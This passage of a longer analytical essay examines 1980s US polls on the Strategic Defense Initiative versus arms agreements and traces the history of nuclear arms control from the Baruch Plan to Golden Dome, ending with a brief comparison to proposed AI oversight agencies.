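| Gallup, May 1983 | Oppose or still favour a freeze that stops both countries developing defences | 23% | 63% |
| Finkelstein, California, February 1984 | Better for peace: a defence able to stop missiles, or a freeze | 52% | 34% |
| Penn and Schoen, April 1984 | If there were a freeze, continue or abandon space defences | 54% | 35% |
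| Los Angeles Times, January 1985 | Wait for research results before negotiating, or ban the research at the start | 33% | 55% |
| Decision Making Information, July 1985 | Continue research even without an arms agreement, or use it as a bargaining chip | 51% | 47% |
| Marttila and Kiley, September 1985 | Develop SDI or keep the ABM Treaty | 37% | 48% |
| ABC/Washington Post, November 1985 | More important: space defences, or arms reductions by both countries | 21% | 71% |
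| Same poll | Refuse or agree to stop SDI if that is the only way to get reductions | 52% | 41% |
| CBS/New York Times, November 1985 | Develop SDI and give up negotiations, or negotiate and give up SDI | 33% | 53% |
| Los Angeles Times, November 1985 | Keep SDI off the bargaining table, or put it on | 53% | 37% |
| Gallup/Newsweek, November 1985 | Resist any limits on SDI, or accept some for a fair arms treaty | 39% | 46% |
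| Harris, October 1986 | Proceed with SDI, or agree to eliminate all strategic missiles | 55% | 36% |
| Yankelovich, October 1986 | Reject or accept Soviet arms cuts in return for keeping SDI in the laboratory for ten years | 69% | 20% |
| Same poll | Develop SDI regardless of negotiations, or use it as a bargaining chip | 54% | 27% |

In the eleven questions asked before Reykjavik, more respondents favoured an arms agreement in six and missile defence in five, though in one of those five the margin was too small to count for much. The four polls of November 1985 are the most useful because all their interviews took place within two weeks. They produced majorities both for giving up SDI in negotiations and for refusing to do so.

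### Mutual limits and American concessions

Some questions applied the limit to both countries, and others only to the United States. Respondents usually favoured the agreement when it bound both. Gallup told people in 1983 that "neither the United States nor the Soviet Union" could develop defences under the freeze, and 63% still favoured it. The Los Angeles Times asked in January 1985 what "the two sides" should do about research, and Marttila and Kiley described a treaty that restrained both nations.

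Respondents usually favoured missile defence when the question asked what the United States alone should give up, even in return for Soviet cuts. Penn and Schoen asked whether American space defences should go ahead after a freeze, and 54% said they should. ABC asked whether the United States should agree to stop SDI, and 52% said no. The November CBS poll was an exception. In it, 53% were willing to give up SDI, but the alternative was to "give up negotiations". In the Los Angeles Times poll, the stated risk was instead that Reagan might "trade away an opportunity" for a defence by putting SDI on the table. People seem to have been reluctant to lose whichever the pollster told them they would lose, missile defence or negotiations.

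Two polls about Gorbachev's October 1985 offer fit this account fairly well. Gallup told respondents that he had proposed halving both countries' strategic missiles and banning space-based weapons, and 47% were in favour and 32% against. Harris, polling for Business Week, told respondents that he would halve Soviet long-range weapons if the United States stopped its research. On paper that is a better deal for the Americans, who would keep all their missiles, yet only 10% called it a fair trade and 37% called it a bad idea. Harris also let respondents say they didn't "know enough to be sure", and 52% did. Both pollsters named Gorbachev, so dislike of him cannot explain the difference. When Harris asked about a version that allowed research and banned only deployment, 27% called the deal fair and 24% called it bad.

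These comparisons use different samples and questions that varied in several ways at once. Nobody randomly assigned respondents to questions about either a mutual limit or an American concession, so that distinction is a plausible explanation for the pattern, but its effect was not measured.

### Whether people believed they had to choose

The ABC poll of November 1985 asked the same people whether arms reductions mattered more than space weapons and whether they would stop SDI to get those reductions. Reductions mattered more to 71% of them, but only 41% would have stopped SDI. Even if the 71% included everyone in the 41% and the 6% who had no opinion on stopping SDI, that leaves 24% of the sample who put reductions first but would not have stopped SDI to get them.

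People who opposed giving up SDI for an arms agreement may have thought the trade was unnecessary. In January 1985 Gallup asked the two-thirds of its sample who had followed the debate whether developing SDI would make an arms agreement more likely. 47% said it would and 32% said the opposite. When the Soviet Union said it would not discuss missile cuts if SDI went ahead, 48% told CBS that the Soviets were "just saying that", and 42% thought they meant it. Reagan insisted that SDI was not negotiable, but 58% told the Los Angeles Times that he was trying to bargain from strength, while 28% said he really would not give it up. People with these beliefs could value an agreement above SDI and still refuse to concede SDI, because they expected a better agreement later.

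Others may have given inconsistent answers to questions they hadn't thought about. Graham thought that without new surveys designed to find out, it was "almost impossible" to say why people wanted SDI as a bargaining chip but also feared it would worsen the arms race. He preferred to publish the contradictions without forcing an interpretation on them.

### Cost and a shield that leaks

Support for SDI depended heavily on how well it would work. In September 1984 the research firm Abt Associates asked a single sample about an American attempt to build a defence against nuclear missiles and bombers, first without conditions and then with them. Support was 80% without conditions. It fell to 57% if a non-nuclear system let 10% of the attackers through, and to 44% if a system with the same leak rate used nuclear explosives. Support was 58% if the system raised defence spending by at least 10%,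 so cost reduced support about as much as a 10% leak did.

A year later, Marttila and Kiley asked about defences that fell further short of full protection. Support was 86% for a perfect system, 44% for one that protected missile sites and some population centres but could not guarantee the safety of many major cities, and 21% for one that protected only missiles, key bases and Washington. Few people expected a perfect system. In a Los Angeles Times poll that November, 10% said SDI would eventually provide a "leakproof umbrella" and 32% said it would reduce the number of missiles getting through.

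Poll questions that describe a working shield therefore measure support for something most people did not expect to get. The California poll of February 1984 compared a freeze with a defence "capable of stopping nuclear missiles", which may be why it is the only clear case in the table where defence was more popular than a limit on both countries' weapons.

Concern about cost affected support for SDI's budget more than support for the project itself. In a November 1985 Los Angeles Times survey, 59% said that $26 billion over five years was too much to spend on research, but 58% said that the country should develop SDI "taking all things into consideration".

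### Changes that wording cannot explain

Some results changed even when the pollster repeated a question exactly. ABC and the Washington Post read out the same arguments for and against SDI three times in 1985, and approval rose from 41% in July to 48% in October and 55% in November. The Los Angeles Times asked twice whether both sides should ban research at the start or wait for results. The share who wanted a ban fell from 55% in January to 41% in November, while the share who preferred to wait rose from 33% to 44%.

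The increase came as Reagan was defending SDI in public and preparing to meet Gorbachev in Geneva that November. Party loyalty was important. Among people who had followed the debate, 77% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats supported development, according to the October Gallup release reprinted in the American Defense Preparedness Association's *Strategic Defense Initiative Fact Book* (1986). But support had risen in both parties since January, from 68% among Republicans and 39% among Democrats, so Republicans rallying to their president cannot fully explain the increase. The prospect of negotiations may have made SDI look more useful as a source of bargaining power.

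The Reykjavik polls of October 1986 are the clearest sign that a president's position affects public opinion, but they also show how hard its effect is to measure. TIME's respondents rejected the Soviet offer by 69% to 20%, and a majority of Democrats agreed with Reagan. But the question was whether "President Reagan" should have accepted, so people were also judging him personally, and TIME asked only the 62% who had followed the summit in the news. When Yankelovich asked, without mentioning Reagan, whether to develop SDI regardless or use it as a bargaining chip, a much smaller majority of 54% chose to develop it.

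After the Iceland summit, the White House ran a publicity campaign to overcome the first impression that the meeting had failed, according to a UPI report in the Reagan Library's *Reading File for Regan/Iceland Summit*. Reagan gave a televised address the day after the summit ended, and his officials met editors and broadcasters. Private polls of 500 people by the White House pollster Richard Wirthlin found that 75% called SDI research good, up from 62% in September. Reagan's job approval rose from 64% just before the summit to 73% two days after it, TIME's *Forward Spin* reported.

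How much of this rise lasted is less certain. Wirthlin's figure for SDI research was already 67% in July 1985, so part of the rise was a recovery from a low September reading. TIME compared 64% support for developing SDI in October 1986 with 59% in November 1985, a small difference. Graham records that the 1985 figure came only from the 77% who said they knew at least a little about the programme.

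People still supported arms control after backing Reagan's refusal. From late October to mid-November 1986, Gallup interviewed 1,585 adults for the Chicago Council, a foreign policy organisation. About 80% favoured negotiating arms control agreements with the Soviet Union, and 67% wanted an immediate mutual freeze if the Soviets would agree. But respondents did not want to hand over an American advantage, and they strongly opposed sharing technical information about missile defence with the Soviets, even though Reagan had offered to do so.

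### Sponsors and the name "Star Wars"

In July 1986, 81% favoured SDI in a poll for the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that campaigned for a strong defence, compared with 52% in a poll by the Associated Press and Media General. The American Defense Preparedness Association, which supported SDI, attributed such differences largely to terminology. The committee's pollsters described SDI as a "research program" to destroy incoming missiles and asked about "going ahead with the research and development phases". They did not mention cost or Soviet reactions.

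Poll results on the ABM Treaty differed even more. In May 1985 Sindlinger, working with the same committee, asked whether people would favour SDI "even if" the United States had to renegotiate or withdraw from its arms agreements, and 69% said yes. Marttila and Kiley first told people that supporters of the treaty credited it with making the world safer, and 37% then chose SDI over the treaty. In July ABC asked the 41% who approved of SDI whether they would still favour it if it meant violating or abandoning the treaty. About 63% of them said yes, or 26% of the whole sample.

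Sponsors may also ask about different versions of the programme. In Sindlinger's poll, 61% would have supported a system that protected only American retaliatory missiles, while in Marttila and Kiley's, 21% would have supported one that protected missiles, bases and Washington. Marttila and Kiley's question added "but not other areas", whereas Sindlinger's just named the missiles. Within each poll, however, support fell as the shield became less complete, so this finding does not depend on which sponsor one trusts.

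The programme's supporters also blamed its nickname. According to a document published by the Reagan Library (2024), surveys found more opposition when the question used the words "Star Wars". The name may have had this effect, but the polls here are weak evidence for it. Sindlinger used the nickname and found that 77% preferred developing the system to the existing strategy of deterrence by threat of retaliation. Harris did not use it in April 1983 and found a majority against. To isolate the effect of the name, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of a sample the same question with only the name changed.

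The American Defense Preparedness Association also argued that Americans became more favourable to SDI as they learned more about it, citing Gallup's finding of 61% support among people who followed the debate. But supporters may have been more likely to follow the debate in the first place. The association's summary misstated Gallup's January 1985 figure as 58%; the Gallup release it reprinted gives 52%. The error made the growth in support look smaller, so it was presumably unintentional.

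### How little people knew

Many respondents who were asked to choose between a missile defence programme and the ABM Treaty knew little about the treaty. When Marttila and Kiley described it in September 1985, 36% said that they had been aware of it and 64% that they had not. Earlier that year the pollster Arthur Finkelstein had asked whether people knew of a treaty "not to protect Americans from a Soviet missile attack", and 83% said no. The document from the Reagan Library states without qualification that 83% of Americans did not know of the treaty, but some of them may have known of it and not recognised, or accepted, Finkelstein's description.

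Graham estimates that about 75% of people also believed the United States already had a fairly effective defence against nuclear weapons, which is what SDI was supposed to provide. In an August 1982 Sindlinger poll, 66% said they were unaware that the country had no means of stopping ballistic missiles, and 86% then favoured deploying a defence. Many respondents had just learned this alarming fact from the question, so the 86% is probably a poor guide to what they would have said in ordinary conversation.

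Many people knew SDI's name but not what it involved. By September 1985, 69% of respondents had heard of it. Marttila and Kiley asked those people, or possibly all respondents, what exactly it was. The most common answer, a defence against nuclear weapons, came from 19%, and 26% were not sure. At most about a quarter of the public followed the debate closely. In October, 45% told NBC News and the Wall Street Journal that they had not heard or read enough to have an opinion.

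Respondents knew so little that they had to rely on what the interviewer told them, which helps explain why small changes in wording had such large effects. They could still have had real preferences, since a voter can want protection from missiles and fewer missiles on both sides without knowing the terms of the ABM Treaty.

### Distrust of the Soviet Union

In January 1976 Harris asked whether the Russians had lived up to the first Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT), the 1972 agreements that included the ABM Treaty. Only 11% said they had, 49% said they had not and 40% were not sure. With so many people unsure, the answers may reflect general opinions of the Soviet Union more than knowledge of any violation.

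Trust was also low a decade later, but most people still wanted agreements. The Los Angeles Times' *Americans Unenthusiastic About ‘Star Wars’ Project* reports on 1,847 adults interviewed in January 1985. Two-thirds said the Soviets could not be trusted to keep their side of a bargain, and fewer than a quarter said they could. More than 80% favoured an agreement for both sides to reduce their nuclear weapons, and nearly as many favoured a freeze. At least 46% of the sample must have both distrusted the Soviets and favoured reductions.

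Verification may explain some of this. When asked how sure they would need to be that the Soviets were complying, 58% wanted absolute certainty and 39% would accept less. Even among those who distrusted the Soviets, almost a third would accept less than complete verification. In the two-country model, these people put a low value on *q*, the chance that the rival complies, but thought an agreement worthwhile if cheating was likely enough to be detected or an arms race was dangerous enough. George Gallup Jr. went further in the November 1985 release reprinted by the American Defense Preparedness Association, writing that lack of trust was the basic reason for Americans' wariness of disarmament treaties and that the vast majority would support them if assured of verification.

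But the demand for absolute certainty is a serious obstacle, because no inspection system can provide it. Reagan offered SDI as a substitute, calling it an insurance policy against Soviet cheating. In Wirthlin's poll after Reykjavik, 62% agreed that SDI was the "only insurance policy" the United States had to make sure the Soviets would reduce their missiles, and 36% disagreed. The Reagan Library file on the same poll reports that 67% thought the Soviet Union hostile and untrustworthy and wanted a hard line, while 32% preferred conciliation. The insurance answers suggest that many people saw SDI as a way to make arms reductions safe and not as an alternative to them, though they are not strong evidence of a considered view, because the president had just used the slogan on television.

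### How stable opinion was

Despite these reversals, repeated questions often drew similar answers over many years. In *The Politics of Failure*, Graham (1989) examined more than 500 surveys from 1938 to 1988 and concluded that attitudes to arms control were relatively stable. People were well aware that nuclear weapons existed but knew very little about the details of policy. Awareness and knowledge of the weapons were about twice as high as for arms negotiations and agreements. This imbalance could have helped SDI, because a new weapon that destroys missiles is easier to picture than a treaty that forbids it, although Graham does not test this explanation.

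In his dissertation, he also found no evidence that opinions spread from political elites to attentive citizens and then to everyone else, and he thought the public was relatively immune to pressure from policymakers. The Safeguard debate supports this view, since the most educated group changed its mind in 1969 and the general public did not follow for more than a year. The jump in Wirthlin's figures after Reykjavik is evidence against it. A president explaining a dramatic event on television may, at least for a few days, have an influence that scientists testifying about radar do not.

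Graham proposed a scale for judging when public opinion is strong enough to affect nuclear arms policy. Support below 50% rarely influences decisions, and a popular president can defy a majority of 50% to 59% at some political risk. At 60% to 69%, the public usually gets its way even against powerful officials, and at 70% or more, opponents seldom challenge the majority. By this standard, the 69% to 79% support for limiting ABM systems between 1970 and 1972 was strong enough that politicians had to take it into account.

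SDI is harder to place on the scale. In November 1985, one poll showed that 71% of Americans put arms reductions ahead of space weapons, but also that 52% would not give up SDI to get those reductions. The first figure implies overwhelming pressure to negotiate, while the second implies that Reagan, as a popular president, was free to do as he liked.

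## What governments did with technical defences and treaties

Polls as contradictory as those of November 1985 left presidents considerable freedom to set their own policies, and their choices varied widely. Harry Truman's government offered to give up the atomic bomb. Richard Nixon fought Congress for a missile defence and then traded most of it away, while Ronald Reagan turned down a deal to abolish nuclear weapons because it would have confined SDI to the laboratory. George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty that Nixon had signed. Nixon's case offers the strongest support for the argument that a technical defence helped to obtain a limit.

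### The Baruch Plan and denatured fuel

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no adequate military defence against atomic weapons was possible and that no country could keep a monopoly of them. They therefore committed to international control, and the State Department asked five consultants to work out how it could operate. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their answer. It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who headed the committee overseeing the consultants, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

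The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should mine all uranium, run every plant capable of making bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. They rejected a treaty that would ban atomic bombs and rely on inspectors to police the ban, because uranium mines and reactors serve both peaceful and military purposes and an inspector would have to judge what the owner intended. Under their plan, a mine opened by anyone else would itself be a violation, so nobody would need to wait for evidence of a bomb. The Authority would also have to develop the technology itself, because inspectors who only policed it would soon know too little to recognise a new danger.

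The plan let countries and private companies keep some of the work, relying partly on a technical safeguard called denaturing. This means mixing uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope of the same element, so that the mixture still runs a reactor but does not readily explode. The added isotope is hard to remove because isotopes of an element behave alike chemically. Countries could run power reactors on denatured fuel with modest supervision. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a government that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs. Only the Authority's own reactors could produce this fuel, so about half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly.

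The press made more of denaturing than the consultants had. Time magazine called the passage about it the "heart & soul" of the report. On 9 April 1946, twelve days after publishing the report, the government released a correction by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, who had helped to write the report. They said in their statement, in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), that no system based solely on denaturing could be safe. A country would need one to three years to build plants that could reverse the process and to treat enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if the plants already existed. The safeguard therefore depended on inspectors being able to establish that nobody had such plants.

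Later evidence weakened the idea for plutonium. In 1977 the United States disclosed that it had successfully tested a weapon made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. This material contains more plutonium-240, which makes a bomb harder to build, than the plutonium normally used in weapons. Jones (2013), a paper on how much plutonium-240 the device contained, notes that the details of the test remain controversial, so the test does not show that every mixture of plutonium isotopes would work. The principle has lasted for uranium, and most power reactors today run on fuel with too little uranium-235 for a bomb. Barnard and colleagues had warned that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move, and that the Authority would have to keep redrawing it.

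Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it but added penalties for violators, which no country could veto. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, the original report had left enforcement out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch presented his version on 14 June 1946. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that American newspapers were almost uniformly favourable, while delegates privately called the veto clause unrealistic.

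Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention prohibiting atomic weapons. The two sides disagreed about who should go first. The United States would have destroyed its bombs only once the Authority could ensure that no other state could build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The Soviet Union would therefore have had to stop its own programme and admit foreign inspectors while the Americans stayed armed. Gromyko's convention would have required the United States to disarm with no inspectors in place. The Soviet position later shifted slightly. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his government seemed to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies.

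The UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an account based on Stalin's papers, reports that he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either. If Gromyko was right, dropping the plan's clause against vetoing sanctions would not have saved it. His recollection doesn't show what Stalin would have done if the Americans had offered to disarm first, which nobody in Washington proposed.

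The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957, as the forum post *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* recounts. Denaturing had made the proposed limit less restrictive, but had not replaced or delayed it. It was abandoned along with the rest of the plan.

### Sentinel, Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

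By the 1960s engineers could build rockets that might hit an incoming warhead, and both superpowers were working on them. In June 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that both countries should limit such defences. Kosygin could not see why anyone would object to a weapon that only shot down other weapons. As Lakoff and York recall, McNamara said in a speech that September that no foreseeable system could provide an impenetrable shield. But Congress and the military were pressing him hard to build something, and in the same speech he announced Sentinel, a thin defence against a small Chinese attack.

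The Sentinel missile defence system would have put nuclear-armed interceptors close to large cities. Residents near Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected, and in 1969 Nixon moved the planned sites to the missile fields of the Great Plains and renamed the system Safeguard. Its purpose changed from protecting people to protecting the missiles with which the United States could retaliate. That August the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, so the programme continued.

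Nixon's government argued that it needed Safeguard to bargain with, and in May 1972 Nixon signed the ABM Treaty. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. According to Lakoff and York, both governments had accepted that no effective defence was available, and both expected limits on defences to weaken the case for more offensive missiles. Neither gave up anything it thought decisive, because each could still deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. Compliance was also fairly easy to check because satellites could photograph the launchers and the huge radars that guided the interceptors.

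The dates suggest that Safeguard helped. Kosygin dismissed the idea of a limit in 1967, when the United States was not building a missile defence, but his government signed one in 1972, after work on Safeguard had begun. But the reasons that Lakoff and York give would have applied without Safeguard, and the Soviet Union had had five years to discover how poorly its own defences worked. The bargaining explanation is plausible but has never been properly tested, because nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have accepted if two more senators had voted against Safeguard.

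The defence itself mattered little afterwards. The only American site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in October 1975, and Congress voted to close it that autumn. The treaty also did not stop offensive arsenals from growing. A companion agreement capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides kept adding warheads even though the treaty had removed one of the main reasons for doing so.

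### The rise of the nuclear freeze

The freeze began with the Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race, a four-page proposal that the defence analyst Randall Forsberg wrote around 1980. She designed it to appeal beyond committed pacifists. It bound both superpowers equally, and she argued that a complete halt would be easier to verify than the complicated ceilings of earlier treaties, using the satellites and other surveillance they already had. According to Santese (2023), in *The SDI*, she thought no disarmament effort would succeed without "middle-of-the-road citizens".

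An early test suggested that she had judged them well. Maar reports in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that activists in western Massachusetts put a mutual freeze on the ballot in November 1980, and that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities Reagan carried the same day. These voters evidently saw no contradiction between supporting a president who promised to rearm and supporting a limit on both sides.

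Reagan's arms build-up, and his officials' careless talk about fighting a limited nuclear war, turned the proposal for a nuclear freeze into a mass movement. Nearly a million people rallied for it in New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982. In August the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by only two votes, 204 to 202. That autumn about 11.6 million people voted for a freeze and 7.9 million against in non-binding state and local referendums. The freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it.

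The White House took the movement more seriously than it admitted. In an April 1982 memo, the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the issue might be the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge". An interdepartmental group set out to convince worried Americans that Reagan's policies would do more than a freeze to prevent nuclear war, and one aide advised adopting the movement's language. The first result was a speech in May 1982 in which Reagan proposed cuts in long-range missiles. This was the opening offer in what became the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START). Santese thinks the movement, Congress and the allies partly forced Reagan into this offer, because he had wanted to finish rearming before negotiating.

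### Reagan's speech and the objections to it

On 16 March 1983 the House opened a new debate on the freeze. A week later Reagan went on television and asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He had not consulted his cabinet, the leaders of Congress or America's allies. Lakoff and York say the Defense and State departments had no chance to review the idea. They contrast this with the atomic and hydrogen bombs, which earlier presidents ordered because they feared an enemy would build them first and specialists thought the weapons could work.

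Specialists were much less hopeful about SDI. Panofsky supported research within the limits of the ABM Treaty but thought the programme too large and too political. Even insiders had doubts. The physicist Edward Teller championed a laser to be powered by a nuclear explosion. *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, an article by SDI's first chief scientist, Yonas, reports that Reagan's own science adviser later called the laser "a pack of lies". In 1983 Yonas led a panel on lasers and particle beams, which found that every design needed many advances in science and engineering. The wider study it was part of therefore proposed spending $25 billion on five years of research before deciding whether to build a defence. Reagan nevertheless told audiences that a system could be ready within a very few years.

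The missile shield itself would also have needed protection. According to *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (Bateman, 2023), an early design stored interceptors in orbiting "garages" that would have been easy targets for Soviet anti-satellite weapons.

Congress paid for the research but never gave Reagan all the money he wanted. For 1986 he asked for about $3.7 billion and received about $2.75 billion. In 1985 his administration claimed that the ABM Treaty allowed tests of new kinds of defence in space, but from 1987 Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond the traditional, stricter reading. Much like poll respondents, a majority in Congress was willing both to fund the search for a technical defence and to uphold the treaty that limited it.

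### Whether SDI undercut the freeze

Some of SDI's supporters hoped it would weaken the nuclear freeze movement. Teller wrote to Reagan in July 1982 that the technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to advocates of a freeze, and a writer at the Heritage Foundation predicted that a satellite defence would upend the movement. Maar concludes that SDI allowed the White House to take momentum away from the campaign. Santese, more cautiously, calls it a partial success. In her account, Reagan's talk of eliminating nuclear weapons reassured the public, and the freeze campaign found it hard to organise protests against something that was still only research. She also notes that Gallup stopped asking about the freeze after September 1984, while pollsters increasingly asked about SDI.

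The movement may instead have declined for reasons unrelated to Reagan's speech. The speech did not stop the House from passing a freeze resolution six weeks later, in May 1983. By then the text called on the two superpowers to decide "when and how" to freeze, and the following week Congress approved money for the MX, a large new missile that a real freeze would have prohibited. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, which Maar thinks increased distrust of the Soviet Union and reduced support for the freeze. The Senate rejected the resolution in November. The movement had also tied itself to a Democratic Party that only weakly supported the idea, and Reagan beat the party's candidate, Walter Mondale, in 49 states in 1984. That election involved so many other issues that the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the freeze.

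Gallup's change of subject shows what pollsters and politicians were arguing about, not what the public wanted. In the autumn of 1986, two-thirds of the Chicago Council's sample still favoured an immediate mutual freeze. The movement's decline therefore seems to reflect a loss of attention and organisation more than a change in public opinion. SDI gave Reagan an answer to the movement's moral argument, which may have relieved the pressure on politicians while barely reducing public support for a limit. Memos about what officials hoped to achieve are not enough to establish how much of the decline those officials caused.

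### Reykjavik

In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland. They agreed that they could eliminate all their nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine SDI to the laboratory. Reagan promised that SDI was purely defensive and repeated his offer to share the results. Gorbachev doubted the offer, since the Americans would not even share the technology of their milk factories. Reagan refused the condition, and the two men went home without an agreement.

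The condition would have restricted the United States little at the time, because SDI had hardly anything to test outside a laboratory. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, understood this and advised the president before the summit to "give them the sleeves from our vest" and let the Soviets think they had won the overcoat. But Reagan believed a future shield would make disarmament safe, and he would not accept a rule that might prevent anyone from finding out whether it worked.

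It is harder to explain why Gorbachev cared so much about an unproven programme. Some of his scientific advisers thought little of it. But his military advisers told him that the Soviet Union was four or five years behind in developing space-based defences, and that the Americans expected a layered defence to let through no more than one missile in a thousand. Yonas, who studied the Soviet documents and interviewed Shultz, calls these claims wildly exaggerated. He suspects that Soviet weapons builders promoted them to get money for their own space weapons, and that American disinformation may have contributed. The Soviet Union was preparing to launch parts of a laser weapon, which failed to reach orbit in 1987.

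Bateman describes a more reasonable fear. A Soviet study had concluded that a leakproof shield was impossible, but officials worried that even a partial defence could weaken their deterrent and that the research would widen America's lead in sensors and software. On either account, the programme influenced the Reykjavik talks almost entirely through what the two leaders expected of it, rather than what it could do.

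### Whether SDI obstructed or produced arms reductions

The case that SDI was an obstacle rests mainly on the sequence of events. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making an agreement on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI. Ten months later the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of ground-based missiles. But Gorbachev kept the condition for long-range missiles, and Reagan left office without a START agreement. The Soviets dropped that condition in September 1989, and the two sides signed START in 1991. Bateman calls SDI the primary obstacle in the strategic arms talks. SDI also helped to prevent limits on anti-satellite weapons. Reagan would not accept such limits because those weapons used much of the same technology as SDI.

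Supporters also credit SDI with promoting reform inside the Soviet Union. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Yonas quotes, thinks it may have done more than anything else to bring that reform about. Gorbachev did tell his colleagues before Reykjavik that a new stage of the arms race would be beyond their strength. But Yonas, who worked on SDI, knew it had few technical achievements and could not substantiate Gaddis's claim. He compares the idea to trying to knock over a sumo wrestler with a feather. Two of Gorbachev's leading scientists rejected the theory, and one called it "nonsense". Their denials are not conclusive, because they had played down SDI at the time and had a reputation to defend.

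Gorbachev's decision in February 1987 to separate the INF talks from SDI is better evidence. According to Bateman, he did so largely because he wanted to curb military spending for the sake of economic reform, and because his advisers had convinced him that countermeasures would be cheap and effective. Pressure from SDI was not a significant factor. If fear of SDI had forced the concession, he should have made it when he feared the programme most, but he made it after he had come to believe that he could cope with SDI.

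SDI may still have made the Soviets more eager to negotiate. In the late 1970s they had been reluctant to limit anti-satellite weapons, but five months after Reagan's speech their leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to stop testing them and proposed that both sides dismantle theirs. A president who saw SDI as a bargaining chip could have used this leverage. Reagan chose not to, because the only thing the Soviets wanted in return was a limit on SDI.

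The freeze movement also has a claim to credit for the treaties. David Cortright, a longtime disarmament advocate, argues in an essay for the Kroc Institute that public pressure had softened Reagan's language and moved him towards arms control before Gorbachev came to power. The memos from 1982 support his claim about Reagan, but they do not explain why the agreements came only after 1985, when the Soviet Union had a leader willing to accept terms his predecessors had refused.

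The programme continued for a few years after the dispute ended. Its managers replaced the garages with Brilliant Pebbles, a design for small interceptors that would each find and hit a missile on their own. Once the Soviet threat receded, they proposed a smaller version to defend against attacks by minor powers. Three tests between 1990 and 1992 all failed to some degree, and in 1993 Bill Clinton cut the funding and turned to land-based interceptors. SDI had delayed START by several years and ended without producing a shield.

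### Leaving the ABM Treaty

Land-based interceptors revived the old conflict on a smaller scale. A defence of the whole country, even a thin one, would have broken the ABM Treaty. George W. Bush wanted one against what he called rogue regimes, so in December 2001 he gave the required six months' notice, and the United States left in June 2002. The treaty allowed either party to withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, and nobody else could overrule that judgement.

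This time the defence did replace the limit. The United States now has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against a small attack from a country such as North Korea. Later decisions about offensive weapons gave each side of the old argument some evidence. Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which called for deeper cuts but had never taken effect. But Bush and Vladimir Putin had just signed a treaty to reduce their deployed warheads, and in 2010 their successors agreed on New START, which limited each country to 1,550. In 2018 Putin presented a new generation of nuclear weapons as his reply to the American withdrawal. He may have wanted them anyway, and he had an obvious reason to blame the United States.

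### Golden Dome and the end of New START

Donald Trump went much further in January 2025, when he ordered a shield against missiles of every kind and from every adversary, including Russia and China. The programme, Golden Dome, revives SDI's idea of interceptors in orbit. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at $175 billion and promised that the system would work before the end of his term. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the same month that space-based interceptors alone would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years, for a system able to stop one or two missiles. Rockets are far cheaper to launch than they were in the 1980s, so SDI's failure does not prove that orbital interceptors must fail now. But the old objection still applies, because an opponent with hundreds of missiles can fire more of them or attack the satellites.

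China and Russia jointly condemned Golden Dome. Unlike SDI, it is not prohibited by any treaty, so it could obstruct only a new agreement. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Golden Dome did not cause the expiry, since the treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. But a successor would require Russia to accept a limit on its missiles while the United States builds a system to shoot them down, which is close to what Gorbachev refused at Reykjavik.

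The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, and IAEA inspectors still check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear fuel to weapons. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it. All these agreements, including those with excellent verification, depended on governments continuing to want them.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

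People have compared AI with nuclear weapons for years. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the United Nations secretary-general has proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested an equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power plants. An agency like the IAEA checks whether governments keep their promises to one another, whereas a licensing commission enforces a country's own law on its own companies and needs no foreign consent.

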